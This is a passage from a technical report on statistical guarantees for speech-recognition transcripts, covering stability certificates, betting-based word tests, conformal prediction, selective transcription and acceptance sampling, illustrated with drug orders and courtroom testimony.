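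A stricter yes-or-no question would avoid this problem. The formula works for any property that a computer can check in a single transcript, so a developer could require that at most one word is wrong and that every number, drug name and negation matches the target. Fewer runs would pass, so the radius would shrink, but the guarantee would cover the words that matter, which someone would have to choose in advance.

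The system prints a single transcript, which can be wrong even when most runs are almost right. Suppose 51% of runs are one word away from the target, with their errors spread evenly over the 11 words, while the other 49% all contain the same completely different sentence. Each correct word then appears in only about 46% of runs, so word-by-word voting would print the wrong sentence. Real runs are unlikely to split so neatly, but a proof has to cover such cases. One remedy is to print a transcript only if more than half of the runs are within one word of it, and to abstain otherwise. If more than half of the runs are also within one word of the target, at least one run is within one word of both, so the printed transcript is at most two words away from the target.

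Computing these certificates was impractical for Olivier and Raj because each recording would have needed tens of thousands of runs, so their working system used voting without a proof.

### Testing for a word and against its rivals

Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *What Was That Again?*, test individual words before choosing a sentence. They point out that unstable output is hard to detect in a recogniser already in use, because there is no true transcript to compare it with. Their method relies on "statistical wealth", a running score that grows as evidence accumulates.

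The first stage, the Two-Sided Atomic Audit, certifies that a token (a word or piece of a word) is present and separately certifies that its rivals are excluded. A Rank-Based Tournament then picks the winning sequence. The method produces certificates for both words and sentences.

Showing that a word is present does not exclude its rival, because a transcript can contain both. Suppose 60% of the runs contain "known allergies" and 40% contain "no known allergies". "Known" and "allergies" appear in every run, so both would easily pass a test for presence. A reader who saw that every printed word had passed might trust the sentence completely. Only a test against the rival, here the word "no", would reveal that 40% of the runs had the opposite meaning.

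Cullen and colleagues report a relative reduction in word error rate of up to 55% on four recogniser architectures. A 55% reduction would mean that a recogniser that got 10% of words wrong would get 4.5% wrong. This is their best result, so a buyer should expect a smaller reduction. They also report higher recall, which would normally mean that more of the spoken words appear in the transcript.

Another of their results may be more useful to someone who checks transcripts. The method lowered the Spearman correlation between confidence and word error rate. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from 1, when they match, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Confidence should be high where errors are few, so a lower correlation makes the score a better guide to which transcripts need checking.

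The paper's benchmark entry lists a word error rate of 5.1% on LibriSpeech and Common Voice, two collections of recordings of people reading aloud. The gain could be larger or smaller in consultations or police interviews, depending on how many of the recogniser's errors vary from run to run.

These improvements are not part of a certificate and belong in a separate column, just as Shamsaie and Modarressi report their provable lower bound separately from the robustness they measured. The strength of a word certificate depends on the statistical test behind it.

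### Testing by betting

The term "wealth" comes from a method of hypothesis testing in which the statistician bets against a claim and treats the winnings as evidence. The numbers below are illustrative, not Cullen and colleagues' settings.

The claim to bet against is that "hydralazine" appears in at most half of the noisy runs. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Every time a run contains the word, the wealth grows by half, and every time a run lacks it, the wealth halves. If the word really appears exactly half the time, the average effect of one run is

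0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

so the game is fair. If the word appears less often than that, the bettor loses money on average. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the claim is false.

The wealth needed to reject the claim follows from Ville's inequality. In a fair or losing game that starts at 1, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. If the chance were higher, a bettor who stopped on reaching 100 would end with more than 1 on average, which a fair or losing game doesn't allow. So a wealth of 100 is enough to reject the claim at the 1% level.

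If the word appears in every run, the wealth is 1.5^11 = 86 after 11 runs and 1.5^12 = 130 after 12, so 12 runs are enough.

A conventional test that fixes the number of runs in advance could use just seven, since the chance of seven straight appearances is at most 1/128 if the claim is true. But if the word is missing from one of the seven, that test has failed, and adding runs until the result looks better would invalidate it. The bettor can continue after a miss, check the score after every run, and stop as soon as it reaches 100. With one miss, reaching 100 takes 14 appearances, or 15 runs in all. This flexibility is useful for transcription because some words need far more runs than others.

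The 1% limit applies to one word. In a sentence of 11 words, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 11%. To keep it at 1% for the sentence, each word can have at most a 1/1,100 chance of a false certificate, so its wealth has to reach 1,100. That takes 18 straight appearances (1.5^17 = 985 and 1.5^18 = 1,478). The sentence's 1% limit is the sum of the 11 words' limits, so it holds even if false certificates tend to occur together.

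| Share of noisy runs that contain the word | Typical runs to reach 100 | Typical runs to reach 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 18 |
| 90% | about 16 | about 24 |
| 75% | about 35 | about 54 |
| 60% | usually never | usually never |

The last row shows a weakness of these stakes. A word that appears in 60% of runs does appear in more than half, but one hit doesn't make up for one miss, so the wealth tends to shrink. With smaller stakes that grow or shrink the wealth by a fifth, it would typically reach 100 after about 230 runs. The bettor has to choose the stakes before seeing each result, so choosing them takes some guesswork.

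Long documents need surprisingly few runs. Keeping the chance of any false certificate at 1% across all the words of a 10,000-word deposition requires a threshold of 1,000,000, but wealth grows exponentially, so a word passes it after appearing in 35 straight runs. The words can also share runs, since each run transcribes all of them. For the 11-word sentence, 18 runs on ten seconds of audio take three minutes of processing, compared with 28 hours for the 10,000 runs in the previous section.

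### What a majority is worth

The saving is so large because the claim is so weak. Twelve appearances establish that the word appears in more than half of the noisy runs on this recording. If one half is all that the test has established, the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(0.5) = 0

The word has a majority for the original recording, but a slight perturbation might remove that majority. The result is still useful because it separates words that the recogniser keeps producing under noise from words it produces only sometimes, but it isn't yet a stability certificate with a specific radius.

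To get a radius, the bettor has to bet against a stronger claim, for instance that the word appears in at most 90% of runs. Even the largest bet that is fair at 90%, which loses everything on a single miss, multiplies the wealth by only 1/0.9 = 1.11 per appearance. The wealth passes 100 after 44 straight appearances, which certifies a radius of 1.28σ. Showing that the word appears in more than 99% of runs takes 459 straight appearances and gives a radius of 2.33σ. For 11 words together, the 90% threshold takes 67 straight appearances and the 99% threshold takes 697.

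Running a ten-second recording 459 times means processing about 77 minutes of audio, far less than 28 hours. A clinic could conceivably do this for a doubtful dose, though hardly for every sentence. At σ = 0.01 the radius would be 0.023, the same as in the previous section's worked example.

The same arithmetic limits what a test can exclude. If "hydroxyzine" doesn't appear in 12 noisy runs, it is probably not the majority output, but it could still appear fairly often. A rival word with a true share of 10% has a 28% chance of not appearing in 12 runs (0.9^12). Showing with 99% confidence that a word's share is below 1% takes 459 runs in which it never appears. A claim that a word has been excluded therefore needs a number, as a claim of certification does.

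If the developer picks the most frequent word in a batch of runs as the candidate and then counts those same runs as evidence for it, the test is biased towards a word that appeared often by chance. The usual solution is to choose the candidate from one batch and test it on fresh runs, as in the smoothing procedure described earlier.

### From certified words to a certified sentence

Certifying each of the 11 words in the doctor's sentence does not necessarily certify the whole sentence. Suppose every noisy run loses exactly one word, and each word is lost equally often. Each word then appears in 10 out of 11 runs, or 91%. With enough runs, every word will pass the betting test, even though no run produces the complete sentence.

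To show that the whole sentence appears in more than half of the runs, a developer needs the words' failure rates to add up to less than 50%. That is an average of less than 4.5% per word for an 11-word sentence and less than 1% for a 50-word sentence. The sum is a worst case, in which no two words fail in the same run. The sentence fails less often if some words fail together, but a developer who wants a guarantee can't assume that they do. Testing the whole sentence directly avoids adding up the rates, but whole sentences rarely repeat from run to run.

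If a system takes a separate vote in each slot and prints the winners, the certificate only requires each word to keep its own majority. No single run has to contain all the winning words. The radius for the sentence is then the smallest of the word radii. If ten of the words have a radius of 0.023 and the "no" has a radius of 0.004, the sentence has a radius of 0.004. A short word that the doctor says quickly could easily have the smallest radius, and averaging the radii over the sentence would hide this.

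Such a guarantee also has to cover the gaps between words, where an extra word could appear. An 11-word sentence has 12 gaps, counting the ones before the first word and after the last. A full guarantee therefore needs 23 tests, 11 for the words and 12 to show that most runs have nothing in each gap. Keeping the overall chance of a false certificate at 1% raises the threshold from 1,100 to 2,300, and reaching it takes 20 straight successes instead of 18.

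Two more runs are worth the little extra work because a lost word would show up in the gaps. If the candidate sentence is "three times a day, known allergies" but a third of the runs have a "no" before "known", all the printed words can still pass. The gap between "day" and "known" will fail, or at least take far longer to pass. A developer who tests only the printed words will miss the dropped "no".

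Another risk of assembling a sentence from separate votes is that no run may have produced the whole sentence. If the drug and the dose each win a majority, at least one run must contain both, but this doesn't hold for three details. One run might have "hydroxyzine, twenty-five milligrams, three times a day", another "hydralazine, twenty milligrams, three times a day", and another "hydralazine, twenty-five milligrams, twice a day". The vote gives "hydralazine, twenty-five milligrams, three times a day", which isn't in any of the three. Here the vote is right, but if the doctor had said twenty milligrams, it would have overruled the only correct run.

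A tournament between sequences can avoid such mixtures if every entrant is a sentence that some run produced. But it then can't repair a sentence as the five-run vote did, because an error-free version may not be among the entrants. Which approach is better depends on whether the recogniser's errors are mostly scattered or mostly come in consistent groups, which needs to be measured for each product.

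### Ruling out one harmful output

Full stability is sometimes more than a reader needs. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which forbids any change to the text, from validity, which forbids only particular harmful outputs. In their example of cleaning advice, an answer that begins "To" instead of "You" is just as safe, but one that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia instead of water is dangerous. Under a stability certificate, both changes count as failures.

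Their method also uses votes, but from many models instead of many noisy recordings. They divide the training data into separate parts and train one model on each, so an attacker who alters one training example can change at most one vote. If 60 of 100 models vote for the intended token, 38 for a harmless alternative and 2 for a harmful one, the intended token is guaranteed to win even after 10 altered examples, because each changed vote narrows its 22-vote lead by at most two. The harmful token has to overtake both of the others to win, which takes at least 32 altered examples, so the guarantee against the harmful output is about three times as strong as the guarantee against any change.

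Their experiments show the same pattern, although the settings differ too much for a direct comparison. In one experiment, they certified that the first 8 tokens of an answer would stay the same, which is fewer than the doctor's sentence contains. In another, with up to 9 altered training examples, they certified more than 90% of outputs against targeted harmful changes over 20 or more tokens. Running so many models for every answer is slow, and they describe the delay as an open problem.

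The idea also applies to noisy recordings. Suppose that "hydralazine" appears in 70% of runs, that nearly all the others contain misspellings such as "hydralizine", and that "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, appears in at most 0.1%. The radius for the exact word is σΦ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52σ. The radius within which "hydroxyzine" can't reach a majority is σΦ⁻¹(0.999) = 3.09σ, about six times as large. If the system prints only words with a majority, a pharmacist could have much better assurance that the wrong drug won't appear than that the right one will be spelled correctly, and avoiding the wrong drug is more important.

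The weakness of this approach is that someone has to name the harmful outputs beforehand. This is manageable for drug names that sound alike, for example by keeping a fixed list of terms and the words they are known to be confused with. It is harder in testimony, where almost any word can matter. Few people would think to list "both of you" as a harmful error for "both of us" until a case depended on who was present.

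### Order, negation and missing words

Testing whether a word appears in the transcript doesn't show where it appears. "Start hydralazine, stop lisinopril" and "Stop hydralazine, start lisinopril" contain the same four words but give opposite instructions. A test could find all four words in every noisy run without showing which instruction the recogniser had produced.

Negation has the same problem. In "No fever, no known allergies", a test for the word "no" can succeed on the first "no" even if the second is missing. In testimony, "I did not see him sign but I did see him leave" can become "I did see him sign but I did not see him leave", which contains exactly the same words. A useful certificate for "not" has to specify its position. A simple way is to fix the candidate sentence, align each new run with it, and count a success only if "not" appears between "did" and "see him sign".

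The table compares the kinds of certificate, taking the 11-word sentence as the example.

| What the certificate covers | Order of words | A "no" or "not" | Missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word is present somewhere | Not covered | Covers only that the negation occurs, not what it negates | Not covered |
| A word is present between its neighbours | Covered for that word and its neighbours | Covers what it negates, if the neighbours make that clear | Covered only in gaps that someone has tested |
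| A named rival is excluded | Not covered, unless the rival is a reordered phrase | Covered if the named rival is the version with the opposite meaning | Covered if the rival is the missing word |
| The sentence is within k = 0.1 of the target | Swapping two different words counts as two errors, so it is ruled out | One lost or added negation is allowed | One missing word is allowed |
| The exact sentence stays the same | Covered | Covered, including a negation that is wrongly absent | Whatever is missing stays missing |

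The exact sentence certificate is the strongest in the table, but like any stability certificate, it can hold for a wrong sentence. If the recogniser drops the quiet "no" in every run, the word tests pass, and the gap test also passes because every run leaves the gap empty.

Invented words may behave similarly. Yan and colleagues found that a recogniser's invented words depended almost entirely on the preceding text and hardly at all on the sound. If that holds for other recognisers, an invented word could stay in the transcript when noise is added to the sound, as long as the text before it stays the same. It could then pass certification more easily than a real word that the speaker mumbled. This prediction is based on one small recogniser, but it would be simple to test on recordings where the invented words have already been identified.

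### When to abstain

A word-level method should abstain when a word's wealth hasn't reached the threshold within the allowed number of runs, when it can't exclude a rival with a different meaning, or when runs keep putting a word into a gap that the candidate sentence leaves empty. A sentence-level method should also abstain when no candidate sentence has enough support, even though most of the individual words do.

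A word may be correct even when the method abstains. A word that appears in 60% of runs may well be what the speaker said, but the stakes in the illustration would usually fail to certify it. The software shouldn't delete words it can't certify. Deleting an uncertified "no", for example, would create the critical error that the method was supposed to catch. The transcript should mark the place and link it to the recording, much as a human transcriber writes "(inaudible)".

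It can also show what the alternatives were. A doctor who reads that the runs were divided between "fifteen" and "fifty" knows exactly what to listen for, unlike one who reads only a warning about the sentence. Ghitu and Wicker sketch a similar display for an AI agent about to transfer money for a client. It shows how much tampering each part of the request could withstand and marks weak details in red, so that a person can check them before the transfer. A drug order could use the same layout, with separate marks for the name, dose and frequency.

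Using a recogniser's own probabilities to flag doubtful words takes much less computation, since it needs only one run. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing lectures and interviews, marks each word as certain or uncertain according to whether its score from Whisper passes a threshold. Whisper scores pieces of text, not words, so the system has to combine the scores for each word. Taking the lowest score or multiplying the probabilities worked about equally well, and both worked better than averaging, which can hide a doubtful piece. If a drug name has three pieces with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.3, the product is 0.29 and the lowest is 0.3, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a probability gives 0.73, which makes the name look fairly safe.

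Whisper can write the same spoken word in several ways, such as "cat", "Cat", or "C" followed by "at", which divides the word's probability among them. These scores can therefore be low because of uncertainty about the spelling rather than the word. Noisy runs avoid this if the software standardises capitals and spelling before it counts. But too much standardising can hide real differences, for example by merging drug names with similar spellings.

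Models are often overconfident when they are wrong, but the two approaches could still work together. A clinic could use the scores from a single run to find the doubtful words, add every number, drug name and negation regardless of score, and use the repeated runs only on those passages. Negations must be included because a recogniser can leave out a "no" and still give high scores to the words on either side. Most of the transcript would then have no certificate, which is acceptable only if the reader can see which passages have one.

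Readers may also think a certificate guarantees more than it does. *Position*, by Cullen and three other researchers, warns of security risks when users expect too much from "guaranteed" robustness. In a transcript, green marks over "known allergies" could discourage a nurse from asking the patient again. A more accurate label would be "same wording in at least 90% of noisy runs", which is clumsy but gives the nurse no reason to skip the question.

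## Guarantees about how often the transcript is right

A stability certificate can be valid even if the transcribed word is wrong. Methods for guaranteeing correctness use the recogniser's mistakes on recordings that people have carefully transcribed to calculate an upper limit on how often it is likely to be wrong on similar recordings. Many of these methods start with the confidence score that recognisers give each word.

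### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score estimates the probability that a transcribed word is right. Scores are well calibrated if about 80% of the words with a score of 0.8 are right, and likewise for other scores. Researchers check this by sorting words into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its words that are right. If a group of 1,000 words has an average score of 0.90 but only 850 are right, the gap is 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across groups, weighted by group size.

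In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, Jia and Van hamme (2026) tested the word confidence scores of a small recogniser they had trained on audiobooks. On other audiobooks, it got 4.6% of words wrong and the scores had a calibration error of 1.67 points. On recordings contributed by American volunteers to a public collection, it got 45.8% of words wrong and the calibration error rose to 23.84 points. Commercial recognisers are far more accurate than this one, but it is still a bad sign that the scores were less reliable on the transcripts that most needed checking.

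Whisper's confidence scores are more reliable. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added speech-like noise to recorded sentences. Word errors began to climb once the noise was as loud as the speech, but calibration stayed fairly stable until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels louder. When the noise was 5 to 18 decibels louder than the speech, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had a score of at least 0.7. Lowering the scores of suspicious tokens cut this to 6.6%. The researchers had removed obvious hallucinations first, so these figures are of little use for judging the risk of invented text.

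Confidence scores can be well calibrated without showing where the errors are. A recogniser that gets 95% of words right could score every word 0.95 and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help a proofreader find the wrong words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates calibration from ranking, which is how reliably right answers score higher than wrong ones. Retraining can improve the ranking. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) turned a copy of Whisper into a model that only scores the words of a finished transcript. On noisy dinner-party conversations, it scored a randomly chosen right word above a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 69% for Whisper's own probabilities.

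Products in use fall short of such guarantees. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested nine recognisers, including those of Amazon, Google and Speechmatics, on 90 three-minute English recordings. Flagging words with low confidence scores caught between 36% and 64% of the errors, depending on the recogniser, and only about half of the flagged words were wrong. These figures overstate how well flagging would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best threshold for each transcript after seeing the right answers. They also had 36 people correct German transcripts while listening to the audio. Participants removed 48% of the errors when low-scoring words were highlighted and 47% when they weren't. They couldn't replay the audio, so highlighting might help more in an office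 where people can.

Missing words are a more basic problem, because only words in the transcript can have a score. The recognisers in this test dropped 7,489 words, which therefore had no scores. Jia and Van hamme left out dropped words for the same reason.

Two methods could partly solve the problem of missing words. *HYSTOC* (Beneš, Kocour and Burget) computes scores from a recogniser's list of alternative transcripts, lined up in slots. Suppose a transcript has lost the "no" before "known allergies". If alternatives with the "no" hold 30% of the probability, the slot contains a blank with a score of 0.7, which would warn a reader that a word may be missing. But the test of these scores didn't count deletions either. *Read What You Hear* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a text-to-speech model to estimate how likely the recorded sounds would be if the transcript were right. A spoken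 "no" missing from the text should stand out, but the method hasn't yet been shown to tell a missing word from a wrong one.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns scores into a guarantee even if they are badly calibrated. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, describe its output as a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a clinic that wants the right transcript in the set 90% of the time, it could work like this:

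1. Collect 999 recorded sentences that the recogniser hasn't trained on, and have people write a reference transcript for each.
2. Run the recogniser on each sentence and keep its list of candidate transcripts with their probabilities. The sentence's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct candidate, so a high score means that the recogniser thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.93.
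4. For each new recording, output every candidate with a probability of at least 1 − 0.93 = 0.07.

For the doctor's sentence, the set might contain the correct version at 0.55, the version with "hydroxyzine" at 0.30 and the version without the "no" at 0.09. A pharmacist who saw all three would know to check the drug and the allergies.

The new sentence brings the number of scores to 1,000. If the new recording resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the right transcript. This guarantee holds even if the recogniser is poor, but a poor recogniser produces larger sets.

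If the correct transcript is missing from the list of candidates for more than 10% of the calibration sentences, no threshold can reach the 90% target. The clinic then has to accept a lower target or generate more candidates.

A product could print a sentence only when its set has a single candidate, and otherwise abstain. But fewer than 90% of the printed sentences may be right, because the 90% guarantee applies to all sentences together. Out of 1,000 sentences, 100 sets may miss the right answer. If 500 of the sets have a single candidate and all the misses are among them, 20% of the printed sentences are wrong.

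### Tests on speech

*Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction* (2021) is an early example. It used prediction sets with a 75% guarantee to fill in words that a recogniser had marked as unknown in a TED talk by Michelle Obama. In *Applying the conformal prediction paradigm for the uncertainty quantification*, Ernez, Arnold and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to whole sentences. They worked mainly at Airbus and intended the method for eventual use on air traffic control instructions, but they tested it on 2,620 audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech.

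The goal was that, for 80% of recordings, the set would contain at least one transcript with a word error rate below 2%. The recordings averaged about 20 words, and one error in 20 words is an error rate of 5%. The set therefore had to contain a perfect transcript for nearly all of them. The sets met the target for about 82% of recordings, but they contained an average of 29 to 44 sentences each. The recogniser's top-ranked transcript was perfect for about 61% of recordings.

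A much higher target could not be met because, even with about 300 candidates per recording, the list included the exact transcript only 84% of the time. Newer recognisers would do better on audiobooks but could easily fall back to this level in a clinic with several people talking. No one will read 30 versions of every sentence, and Ernez and colleagues suggest passing the sets to other software instead.

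They also tried a method that labels each word in the first-choice transcript as correct, wrong or uncertain. The target was for 90% of the labels to be valid, and 91% were, with "uncertain" always counted as valid. But the method labelled about half of the wrong words as correct. Only about 1 word in 18 was wrong, so a program that called every word correct would have been right about 94% of the time.

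Requiring 90% separately for right and wrong words fixes this, but the method then marked between 55% and 68% of all words as uncertain, so a reader would have to check more than half the transcript. Ernez and colleagues think more data would help, since they had only a little over four hours of audio for training, calibration and testing. The guarantee still doesn't cover dropped words, because the method labels only words that appear in the transcript.

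### What "on average" leaves open

A 90% guarantee for a clinic's sentences doesn't mean that the sentence in front of the pharmacist has a 90% chance of being right. Suppose that nine sentences in ten come from clear speakers, and that their sets contain the right transcript 99% of the time. The sets for everyone else could be right only 9% of the time and the clinic would still reach

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90

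A patient with slurred speech after a stroke belongs to the second group, and nothing in the 90% figure reveals this.

The clinic can calibrate separately for groups it can identify in advance, as Ernez and colleagues did for short and long recordings. Each group needs its own reference transcripts, and the guarantee is still an average over that group. Dividing the groups further cannot produce a guarantee for a single sentence, because the method cannot determine whether a particular sentence is right.

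The result also depends on which recordings are in the calibration set. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which applies a related method to language models, points out that its guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration sentences, the true rate behind a 90% guarantee will usually lie between about 88% and 92%. With 99 sentences, it could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%. A buyer who gets only one calibration might prefer a stricter guarantee, such as the one provided by the Learn then Test method in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). That method keeps the error rate below the limit with high probability over the choice of calibration data, instead of on average.

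### Bounding the errors in what the software keeps

Most readers want one transcript with few errors, and would accept some gaps. Selective transcription prints only the passages that pass a test and sends the rest to a person. In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept an utterance from a conversation only if two versions of Whisper produced the same text and GPT-5 flagged nothing odd in it. Children's speech is hard to transcribe, and each version of Whisper made errors in 25% to 53% of the utterances.

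| | Dutch | English |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances kept | 40.5% | 21.0% |
| Kept utterances with an error | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The second row would mean little without the first. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes this point about software that reads financial documents, and recommends choosing the threshold on one sample and testing it once on another. The test for oddness also rejects correctly transcribed speech that is ungrammatical or repetitive, which could be most of what a frightened witness says in a police interview.

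Lathouwers and colleagues measured these error rates but didn't guarantee them. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that ordinary acceptance thresholds generally don't control the error rate among accepted answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a simple way to control this rate. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the errors among accepted calibration examples and calculates a cautious upper limit on the true error rate. The developer then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit below the target.

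*LEC* (2025) controls the average error rate instead, which lets it accept more answers. With a 5% target, one language model's accepted answers were wrong 4.97% of the time, averaged over 500 random splits of the data. An average that close to the limit suggests that many splits exceeded it. Both methods were developed for question answering, but they need only a yes-or-no judgement for each example, so they could be applied to transcripts by judging whether each sentence contains a critical error.

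Some guarantees, such as the one in *Pause and Reflect*, limit confident errors as a share of all cases, including those on which the system abstains. A system that prints nothing therefore satisfies the guarantee, and the error rate in the printed text can be higher than the limit. If 1% of all sentences are both wrong and printed, and the software prints only a fifth of all sentences, then 5% of the printed sentences are wrong.

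There is also a minimum to how much the software has to withhold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a formula, which in its simplest form is

share withheld ≥ (overall error rate − target) / (1 − target)

In the dictation test by O'Kane and colleagues, 44% of Whisper's reports had at least one clinically significant error. To reduce that to 5% of the accepted reports, a hospital would have to withhold at least 0.39/0.95 = 41% of all reports, even with a score that identified the bad ones perfectly. Real scores are much less accurate, so a hospital should expect to send well over half of its reports to a typist.

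Withholding a few words loses less of the transcript than withholding a page. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, trained a small version of Whisper to put a placeholder where its output was uncertain. The training examples had placeholders where the recogniser had dropped words or got them wrong, so the model could in principle learn to mark where a "no" was missing. This training improved the transcripts much more than simply replacing low-scoring words did.

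The researchers also asked 42 people whether they found a transcript with errors or one with placeholders more reliable. The answers implied that a placeholder is about half as bad as a wrong word. That ratio surely understates the difference for drug names, because a reader would phone to check a missing name but would prescribe from a wrong one, such as "hydroxyzine".

### Acceptance testing and the rule of three

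A buyer can also ignore the scores and check a random sample of the output. Unlike the percentages in transcription contracts, this can count critical errors directly. Suppose checkers compare n sentences with the audio and find no critical errors. If the true share of sentences with such an error is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

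(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Sentences checked, none with a critical error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95%, or 1 in 34 |
| 300 | 0.99%, or about 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.30%, or about 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 0.10%, or about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or about 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 sentences contain a critical error therefore takes about 3,000 sentences without one. At ten seconds each, that is more than eight hours of audio, and careful checking takes longer than listening. Even at that rate, a 10,000-word deposition averaging ten words per sentence would contain about one critical error.

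A good recogniser can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 1 in 3,000, three times better than the claim, it has only a 37% chance of transcribing 3,000 sentences without an error. To pass 95% of the time, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 60,000. A plan that allows one error gives a good recogniser a better chance of passing but requires just under 4,750 sentences. As with the tests on noisy runs, the buyer has to choose the plan beforehand or use a betting method from the start.

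The bound also depends on how many errors the checkers catch. If they notice 80% of critical errors, a sample of 3,000 in which they find none supports a claim of 1 in 800, not 1 in 1,000. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines a similar problem in software that turns questions into database queries, where a lenient test of correctness changes the certified error rate.

Where the sample comes from matters. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study searches such as legal discovery, in which software selects documents for lawyers to read. They prove that reading the selected documents, however many, cannot establish an upper limit on how many relevant ones the software missed. That requires sampling the rejected documents. For transcripts, this means that a clinician who checks only the flagged passages learns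 nothing about errors in the others.

This approach also shows that sampling can do little for a single document. Suppose software leaves 10,000 sentences unflagged. To rule out ten or more critical errors among them with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check a random sample of about 2,600 and find no critical errors. Ruling out even one would take a sample of 9,500. In a deposition with 1,000 sentences, the lawyers would have to check 950, which saves little work over checking them all.

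Random sentences aren't enough if they come from only a few people. Mansoor and colleagues, who tested a single speaker, state that their confidence intervals cover variation between messages but not between speakers. Suppose a recogniser makes critical errors with one speaker in 20 and hardly ever with anyone else. A test with 30 speakers has a 21% chance of including none of the difficult ones, however many sentences each person reads. Applying the rule to speakers gives a bound of about 10%, so even if the test finds no errors, as many as one speaker in ten could have serious trouble with the product.

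### A new accent, clinic or model version

All these guarantees assume that new recordings come from the same source as the tested ones. The numbers can change quickly when they don't. Suppose 0.05% of sentences from speakers with familiar accents contain a critical error, and 0.5% from speakers with an accent that is rare in the recogniser's training data. If the second group supplied 2% of the test sentences, the overall rate was

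0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 0.5% = 0.059%

which is well under 1 in 1,000. In a clinic where they supply 40%, the rate is 0.23%, or more than 1 in 500. The recogniser hasn't changed and the test was honest, but the claim is now wrong by a factor of two.

Jia and Van hamme trained a small add-on to correct their recogniser's confidence scores. On audiobooks, it cut the calibration error from 1.67 points to 0.35. On the volunteers' recordings, the same add-on left an error of 18.62 points, but retraining it on 20,000 of those recordings reduced the error to 2.27. Calibration can therefore be adapted to a new setting, but this requires reference transcripts from that setting.

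A new clinic may also have a different microphone or a noisier waiting room, and even the same speaker's emotional state may change. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence scores varied with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance. A confidence threshold that a court set using calm administrative hearings might not suit testimony from a witness who is crying.

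The claim doesn't carry over to a new model version, even if the speakers and the room stay the same. The new version may get fewer words wrong overall but make a critical error that the old one never made. The buyer can test it on the old recordings, which is much cheaper than creating a new test because the reference transcripts already exist. This only works if the developer hasn't used those recordings to improve the product. Otherwise, a clean result may only mean that the developer fixed the errors on those recordings.

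### The two families on one sentence

Suppose the software prints "Start hydralazine twenty-five milligrams three times a day, no known allergies". The table shows what the pharmacist could learn from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability certificate for the sentence | This output stays the same under any change to this recording up to the certified radius | The hospital uses the certified system, including its repeated noisy runs | Hundreds or thousands of runs for this recording, but no reference transcript |
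| Conformal set | Sets like this one contain the right transcript for at least 90% of recordings | This recording resembles the calibration recordings | About 1,000 reference transcripts, and several candidates to read |
| Bound on accepted sentences | At most, say, 1% of the sentences that the software prints are wrong | The same resemblance, and the same threshold | Reference transcripts, and a person to handle everything withheld |
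| Clean sample of 3,000 | Fewer than about 1 in 1,000 sentences contain a critical error, with 95% confidence | The same resemblance, and checkers who notice critical errors | 3,000 careful checks, and no extra computing for this sentence |

The guarantee in the first row is the only one about this recording, and the only one that would be just as valid if the doctor had said "hydroxyzine". The other three are about whether the words are right, but not about this sentence in particular.

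The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. A developer could use the share of noisy runs that agree on a sentence as its confidence score, then calibrate that score on recordings with reference transcripts. A person would review the sentences whose transcripts change under noise. Sentences with stable but wrong transcripts would count as errors in the calibration data, and no threshold could separate them from the correct ones because they score just as high. If they made up 2% of the most stable sentences, the developer couldn't use this score to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%.

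## Certified vocabularies for drugs, doses and legal terms

A certified vocabulary is a fixed list of words with a stated guarantee, established across many recordings. For example, a developer might guarantee that when speakers like those in its tests say any of 500 listed drug names, the transcript has the right name at least 99% of the time. The guarantee covers future recordings of the same kind, unlike a certificate for a word in one recording, which covers only that recording.

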